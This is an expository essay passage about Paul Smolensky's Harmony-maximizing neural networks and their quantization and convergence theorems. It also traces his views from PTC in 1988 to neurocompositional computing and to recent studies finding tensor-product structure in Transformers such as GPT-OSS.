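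A local maximum may have much lower Harmony than the global maximum, which a grammar requires. Smolensky adds random noise, which sometimes moves the network to a state of lower Harmony and so lets it escape a local maximum. The temperature T sets the amount of noise. If T stays fixed, the network eventually visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(H/T), where H is the state's Harmony. When two states differ in Harmony by 1, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. Lowering T slowly enough brings the network to the global maximum, but this is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited time.

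With linear units, H has only one peak, so the network doesn't need noise yet, but that peak is usually in the wrong place.

Suppose one position in a structure can hold either A or B, and the input favours A with strength 0.6 and B with strength 0.5. Leaving out the internal weights, a state with an amount *a* of A and *b* of B has Harmony 0.6a + 0.5b − ½(a² + b²). Pure A has Harmony 0.1 and pure B has 0. The maximum is 0.305, at 0.6 of A and 0.5 of B, but that state doesn't correspond to any symbol structure. Smolensky calls the set of points that do encode symbol structures "the grid". When constraints conflict, the best state is generally off the grid, at a compromise between the structures that each constraint favours.

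Rounding to the nearest grid point would work here, since A is nearer than B. But in a large structure, where the choice at one position affects what fits at the others, the grid point nearest to the best blend may not be the best grid point.

### Getting back onto the grid

Smolensky, working with Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis, adds a process called quantization. Theorem 6.1.1 states that there is an equation, ds/dt = Q(s), that has an attractor at every grid point: a state that starts close enough to the point moves towards it. The complete network combines this process with the noisy climb:

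$$ds = \big[\lambda \nabla H(s) + (1-\lambda)\,Q(s)\big]\,dt + \lambda\sqrt{2T}\,dB$$

Here ds is the change in the state during a short time dt, ∇H(s) is the direction in which Harmony rises fastest, Q(s) is the pull towards the grid, called quantization, and dB is a random push. λ controls the balance between raising Harmony and quantization. While λ is large, the network mainly raises its Harmony and can hold blends of many structures. As λ and T fall to zero, the noise disappears and quantization takes over, so the network finishes on the grid.

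If λ falls too quickly, quantization can pull the state to a nearby grid point before the network has reached the best one, so that the network outputs a complete but incorrect symbol structure.

In the Royal Society paper, Smolensky has separate theorems for the noisy climb, which ignores discreteness, and for quantization, which ignores Harmony, but none for the two combined. He acknowledges that "effective computability has not been proved" and relies on simulations instead. In a range of simple models of language processing, the combined network reliably found the best structure when λ and T fell slowly enough. He gives no error rates or network sizes in either 2012 paper, and in the Cambridge paper he calls the applications "very simple", so the simulations show that the method can work but provide little evidence of how well it handles long sentences.

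### One Harmony function for knowledge and mistakes

The simulated networks also made mistakes when they had to finish too quickly. Linguists distinguish competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do, including slips of the tongue. Smolensky hopes to explain both with the same Harmony function. The best structure represents competence. The network also produces other structures, and in several simulations the probability of each was roughly proportional to e^(H/T).

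If T is 0.5, an error whose Harmony is 1 below that of the correct output occurs about 135 times for every 1,000 correct outputs, and an error 3 below occurs two or three times. Faithfulness penalizes dissimilarity, so errors should usually resemble the intended word, and markedness penalizes violations of the grammar, so errors should rarely be ungrammatical. Smolensky reports that the simulated errors had both properties, as human errors do. These predictions are an advantage over a grammar that only separates good sentences from bad ones, although many other theories would also predict that people usually make small mistakes.

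Optimality Theory by itself is a theory of competence. On paper, a linguist evaluates a potentially infinite set of candidates against every constraint, which no speaker could do one candidate at a time. In an abstract for the Cognitive Science Society workshop *Optimality Theory as a General Cognitive Architecture* (2011), Smolensky objected that people often mistake this evaluation for a model of processing. The network never lists the candidates. It moves through blends that encode no single tree, and only its final state has to make sense as a symbol structure. This part of the theory therefore gives him a better case than the linear associator did for saying that the process doesn't manipulate symbols.

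### How much the 2018 theorems prove

In 2014, Smolensky, Goldrick and Mathis conjectured that a network of this kind solves two problems: finding the structure with the highest Harmony, and producing every other structure with a probability proportional to e^(H/T). In *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics* (2018), Tupper, Smolensky and Cho proved versions of both claims for a somewhat different network.

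They replace the separate pull towards the grid with a penalty. The network climbs a total Harmony, H + qQ, where Q is now a number that equals zero on the grid and is negative everywhere else. If y is the amount of a given symbol in a given position, then

$$Q = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{positions}} \Big\{ \Big[\sum_{\text{symbols}} y^2 - 1\Big]^2 + \sum_{\text{symbols}} y^2(1-y)^2 \Big\}$$

The last part is zero only if every amount is 0 or 1, and the first part then ensures that each position contains exactly one symbol. Q is about −0.136 for the blend of 0.6 of A and 0.5 of B. With q = 2, the blend's total Harmony drops from 0.305 to 0.033, which is below pure A's 0.1.

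When q is large, total Harmony has a peak near every grid point, and the distance from the peak to the point shrinks in proportion to 1/q. In the same example, when q = 10, the peak for A is at about 0.99 of A and 0.05 of B. The network now has as many peaks as there are structures, so it needs noise to avoid stopping at the wrong one.

Tupper and colleagues prove that if q and T stay fixed, the network's states approach a stable distribution. As q grows, this distribution concentrates around the grid points, and each structure's share becomes proportional to e^(H/T). This supports using Harmony to predict how often different outputs occur. But the result applies to a network that has had time to reach its stable distribution. The errors in the 2012 simulations came from networks that had to stop too early, so the evidence for those errors is still the simulations themselves.

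They also prove that, for a large enough fixed q, the network converges to the highest peak with probability 1 if T falls in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the elapsed time. Cooling at this rate is extremely slow. If the network takes 1,000 units of time to reach some temperature, it needs a million to reach half that temperature and a trillion to reach a quarter of it.

A brain has to finish, so Tupper and colleagues also show that some finite schedule gets the network within any chosen distance η of the correct grid point, with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They estimate the time required as roughly

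$$\exp\!\left[\frac{\max(1/g,\; 1/\eta)\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{g}\right]$$

where g is the difference in Harmony between the best structure and the second best. A small g is especially costly, and strict ranking tends to make it small. If the strongest constraint can have a weight of only 1, the three weights from the earlier example become 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Two candidates that differ by one violation of the lowest constraint are then only 0.01 apart, which puts a factor of at least 10,000 in the exponent.

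Some of this difficulty comes from how general the problem is. The theorems cover any pairwise scoring of a finite set of structures, which includes hard problems such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. Grammars may be easier. Conventional programs can parse a sentence in time proportional to the cube of its length if the grammar is context-free, meaning that each rule rewrites a single symbol regardless of its neighbours. Tupper and colleagues don't use any special properties of grammars that might give the network a similar guarantee. They point out that proteins fold quickly despite estimates that the underlying optimization should take very long, and suggest that the brain may be similar. The comparison makes fast computation conceivable but isn't evidence that the network achieves it.

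The brain might also use a better schedule. In the proofs, q is large from the start, and Tupper and colleagues estimate that the schedules are very slow. In the 2014 model, q starts small so that the network can settle near the best blend before quantization forces a choice. In a later model of sentence processing, q rises while T stays fixed. Tupper and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover either of these two schedules, so the schedules used in models of language still have no proof.

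## Where do the papers stand between PTC and neurocompositional computing?

Smolensky had already separated the conscious rule interpreter from the intuitive processor in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He called his position PTC, after the title, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from other researchers and his reply. By 2022, when he and his colleagues described "neurocompositional computing", he viewed symbols more favourably. Learning was central to PTC, was later reduced to a footnote, and was central again in neurocompositional computing.

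### A network that seems to know Ohm's law

According to PTC's central hypothesis, the intuitive processor "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description". The conceptual level is that of the concepts people consciously use, and corresponds roughly to the symbolic level in the 2012 papers. A symbolic account of intuition therefore has to leave something out, stay informal or hold only approximately. Smolensky expected symbolic accounts to describe conscious rule-following much better.

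One of Smolensky's examples was a network he built with Mary Riley that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. If the question has a single answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer, as though Ohm's law were written inside it. If the question contains contradictory facts, the network satisfies as many of the circuit laws as it can, whereas a strict logical system can deduce anything from a contradiction. Smolensky compares symbolic accounts of such a network to Newtonian mechanics, which explains much about a world that is really quantum-mechanical.

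In his reply to the commentators, Smolensky places PTC between two other positions. Implementationalists hold that a network underlying thought runs a symbolic program exactly, as a computer's circuits do. Eliminativists hold that network theories will leave symbolic theories with no scientific role. Smolensky calls his position limitivist, because networks behave more and more like symbol systems as certain quantities approach their limits. For example, the number of units or the settling time may grow towards infinity, or the overlap between stored vectors may shrink to zero.

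### Exact theorems and approximate minds

In the Cambridge paper, Smolensky writes that the functions of intuition are "often well approximated by symbolic descriptions", where in 1988 he had claimed only a rough match. Part of the change is that the 1988 claim was about how intuition works from moment to moment, while the 2012 claim is only about which output goes with which input. Even in 1988, Smolensky thought that hard rules could describe this input-output relation well under ideal conditions.

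The 2012 theorems about trees, however, are exact, because Smolensky leaves out the context dependence he had emphasized in 1988. He had imagined finding the pattern for COFFEE by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without it. The remainder includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee would give a different remainder, so COFFEE has a family of related patterns rather than a single one. In a tensor product representation, by contrast, a filler has the same vector in every role.

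In his 1988 reply, Smolensky says that a low-level account implements a high-level one if the system's high-level states change exactly as the high-level account describes. By that definition, a linear associator that receives only trees implements the one-step procedure that moves every symbol to its new place. This creates a difficulty for PTC, which denies that the networks underlying intuition implement symbolic procedures.

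The 2012 mathematics is compatible with PTC if the theorems describe the limit. To get exact results, Smolensky assumes infinitely many units for trees of unlimited depth, vectors that don't interfere with one another, and unlimited time to search for the best structure. These are close to the limits he had listed in 1988. A real network has too few units and too little time, so its symbols blur, and it may stop at a blend of structures or at the wrong one. The theorems don't show how close a brain-sized network comes to it, so the claim that the limit is "often well approximated" remains an empirical conjecture.

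In 1988, Smolensky thought it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks. He answered that worry in 2012 by proving that networks compute a large family of functions on trees. In 1988 he also thought networks might challenge a strong form of Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every well-defined computation, but he disclaimed that ambition in 2012.

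This progress came with losses, including PTC's account of learning, which has no counterpart in the 2012 papers. PTC's hypotheses cover how connection weights change with experience, and Smolensky uses this to explain why a child who says "went" may later start saying "goed". The connections that produced "went" worked well when the child knew only a few verbs, most of them irregular. Once the child has learned many regular verbs, those connections must compete with strong new ones that add "-ed".

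### The central paradox of cognition

In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) turn to artificial intelligence. They start from what they call the Central Paradox of Cognition: the brain is a neural computer, yet it also seems to be one that builds and processes structures made of parts. They resolve it with two principles that they think a mind must satisfy at once.

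Under the Continuity Principle, a system encodes and processes information with real numbers that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. What a network learns about *lock* carries over to *fasten* because the two words have nearby vectors. Continuity also lets training improve the weights gradually. Under the Compositionality Principle, a system encodes something complex by combining encodings of simpler things, and processes the whole by combining the results for the parts. Knowledge of *lock* therefore carries over to *lockable*. Compositionality also separates the two meanings of *unlockable*, since [un [lock able]] means "can't be locked" and [[un lock] able] means "can be unlocked".

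They argue that joining a symbolic program to a separate neural network would not be enough, because a single encoding can need both principles. Some speech sounds, for instance, belong partly to one position in a word and partly to another. Blends, which were mainly a stage on the way to a discrete output in the 2012 grammar networks, become useful representations in their own right.

Smolensky and colleagues then describe the history of AI in these terms. Symbolic programs lacked continuity, and twentieth-century neural networks lacked compositional structure. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have some of both. At each layer, a Transformer updates the vector for each word with a weighted sum of information from other words, and the weights form a graph of links between the words. But this graph isn't available to later layers, so Smolensky and colleagues consider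 Transformers only the first generation of neurocompositional computing. In the second generation, designers build explicit tensor encodings of structure into the network.

They teach three networks to copy five digits, training them without any sequence that has a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place, and so on. A network with the new encodings learns to copy the missing sequences from less data than a Transformer, which does better than an older recurrent network. The experiment supports building in structure when data is scarce. It only weakly supports their larger claim that compositional structure, along with more data and computing power, drove the recent progress in AI, because copying five digits is very far from what language models do.

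| | PTC, 1988 | The two papers, 2012 | Neurocompositional computing, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic descriptions | Rough for intuition, good for conscious rule-following | Often good for the functions, wrong for the process | Good for most of cognition, and a guide to designing networks |
| Mathematics | Hypotheses, with results from small models | Definitions and theorems | Tensor encodings inside trained networks |
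| Learning | Part of the theory | Set aside | Sets the weights |
| Object | The mind | The mind, as idealized neural computation | AI systems, with the mind as the model |

### Training a network to use the tree operations

*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that learns which of the linear operations for building and taking apart trees to apply. At each step, a Transformer assigns weights to three operations (extract the left branch, extract the right branch, build a new tree) and to the trees in a memory. The system applies all three operations to weighted mixtures of the trees, sums the results in proportion to the operations' weights, and stores the sum as a new entry in memory. Because each step is continuous, training can adjust the weights gradually until the final tree is correct.

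The tree machine stores every intermediate tree, unlike the linear associator of 2012. When one operation has nearly all the weight at each step, anyone can read the machine's run as an ordinary program.

The first version needed a lot of memory because tensor product representations grow exponentially. In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024), Soulos and colleagues save space by storing only the positions that a tree fills. This moves back towards giving each position its own storage, which Smolensky wanted to avoid in 1990.

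### A symbolic program for a Transformer

Smolensky himself went further towards symbolic programs in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, a 2024 preprint with Fernandez and colleagues that appeared in a journal in 2025. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Smolensky and his colleagues devised a programming language of productions (if–then rules over symbols) and a compiler that turns a program in this language into the weights of a Transformer, which then executes the program exactly.

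In the Royal Society paper, Smolensky denied that his networks ran an algorithm over symbols. The compiled Transformer does run one, written by its designers, so it is an implementation in the sense Smolensky used in 1988.

It doesn't refute the 2012 claim, which concerned human intuition and the networks that Smolensky proposed for it. It shows what a Transformer can do, which may not be what a trained language model does. PTC also had a place for productions. Smolensky suggested in 1988 that a network could store them as patterns of activity and recall them one at a time, but he offered this as an account of conscious rule-following. Still, he was now using a step-by-step symbolic program to explain an ability that trained networks have.

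### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

In 1988 Smolensky had suggested another way to use learning, which was to train networks and then analyse the representations they develop. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky did this in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019). They trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to reproduce sequences of digits, and found that tensor products closely matched the networks' vectors. The evidence was weaker for four networks trained on real sentences, because a representation that ignored word order matched their vectors nearly as well.

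McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply the same method, now called DISCOVER, to much larger networks. The experimenters first decide which fillers and roles an input contains. They then train a formula to reproduce the vector E that the network computes for each input:

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Training determines the filler vectors f, the role vectors r, the matrix W and the constant vector b. The experimenters then replace the network's vector with the one computed from the formula and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right output.

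If the roles are positions counted from the left, the formula requires that replacing Q with V at the front of a list change the vector by the same amount whatever the other letters are. A network trained by trial and error need not meet this requirement.

In the simplest experiment, ten recurrent networks learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. With roles that count a letter's position from both ends, the formula's vectors led to the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in every network. Roles that identify a letter by its two neighbours did worse, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 of the two-ended kind, so the good fit isn't just due to having more numbers to adjust. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, a formula without positions also worked well.

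The experimenters next studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They took the vector that each model computes for the full stop after a sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula's vectors worked perfectly with the roles of subject, verb and object. But for more complicated sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on syntax, which makes the results mixed for the 2012 theory, in which sentences are trees.

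### Replacing and editing GPT-OSS's vectors

A separate decoder can't show what a language model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, perform six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, turning active sentences into passives, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into questions. For every part of the input that varied, they replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers with the formula's vectors and had the model answer from those.

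Here the best roles were specific to the task. The vector for each word or symbol also had to encode the earlier ones, each with a role that combined its position with the current word's position. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for *poet* includes *spy* in the role "subject noun, from the object noun". GPT-OSS was almost as accurate with vectors built from these roles as with its own. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

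GPT-OSS has no special mechanism for tensor products, yet its vectors seem to contain the sort of structural information that second-generation networks were supposed to add. This fits poorly with the 2022 diagnosis of Transformers.

The experimenters also edited parts of the vectors. To change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 into an 8, they subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in that position and added its vector for 8. A successful edit makes GPT-OSS answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move *polite* from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and GPT-OSS would rewrite the sentence as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

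These edits bear on Fodor's complaint that the constituents of a tensor product can't cause anything. In GPT-OSS, changing a constituent usually changes the behaviour as its symbolic role would lead us to expect. Editing a single word's own vector was usually enough to change which word it was, but was much less effective at changing its position, so structural information seems to be spread across several words' vectors.

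But a good fit doesn't identify the exact code. Roles based on position from both ends can reproduce a code based only on position from the left. Several rival schemes for binding fillers to roles are also special cases of the formula, so they would pass the same tests. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that networks bind fillers to roles in some systematic way.

To test that claim, they withheld some pairs when training the formula. For example, the training data might leave out C in third position but include C elsewhere and other letters in third position. If the network stored "C in third position" as an unanalysed unit, the formula would have no basis for predicting that pair's vector. The formula predicted the withheld pairs well for almost all the networks, including GPT-OSS on all of its six tasks except arithmetic. The arithmetic task has so few numbers and positions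 that GPT-OSS may have learned a separate code for each pair, or the method may have missed a systematic code.

Systematic codes also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly vectors only for combinations in the training data. If so, their results don't provide the guarantee of systematicity that Fodor wanted from an architecture.

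### Why 0.96 is better than 0.71

The most surprising result came from the full stops after complicated sentences. The decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the vectors at GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the formula's imitations of those vectors, even though it had trained only on the originals.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the original vectors have a symbolic structure with deviations. The decoder learns to rely on the structure, and the formula supplies a cleaner version of it. They take this as support for limitivism. The edits work more reliably than they should if the symbols were just a convenient summary, as eliminativists might hold. The average of 0.903 is also lower than implementationalists would expect, since on their view GPT-OSS should treat its symbols exactly as a symbol system does.

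The case against eliminativism is stronger than the case against implementationalism. An implementationalist can reply that every physical device has some noise, and that some of the failed edits may come from badly chosen roles or a poor fit, not from GPT-OSS. The comparison of 0.71 with 0.96 fits a noisy implementation as well as it fits limitivism, because the formula receives the words and their positions directly and so can restore information that has faded from the full stop's vector.

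Limitivism also holds that networks should come closer to symbol systems as some quantity grows. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether that quantity is training, network size, numerical precision or something else, and the gap between 0.71 and 0.96 doesn't show a trend in any of them.

Smolensky's other reason for preferring limitivism was that the deviations might be useful, as when the circuit network handles contradictory facts. The six GPT-OSS tasks can't show this, because a short symbolic program could solve each of them perfectly. They don't require the blends or the balancing of conflicting demands that Smolensky used to explain grammar.

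Smolensky co-wrote both the 2019 and 2026 studies, so work by other groups is especially valuable. McCoy and colleagues cite two such groups, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) and Bronzini and colleagues (2025), who developed methods for reading similar filler–role information out of Transformers. These methods can show that the information is present, but they don't reconstruct the whole vector.

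All this evidence concerns representations, but the 2012 theorems also concern processing. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow, and they don't claim that GPT-OSS ever computes a tensor product. GPT-OSS turns active sentences into passives, a task similar to Smolensky's example about George Bush, but the experimenters leave the conversion to the model's own layers. Those layers could be using a single matrix like Smolensky's or a sequence of symbolic steps like the compiled Transformer's, and the same vectors would be consistent with either.
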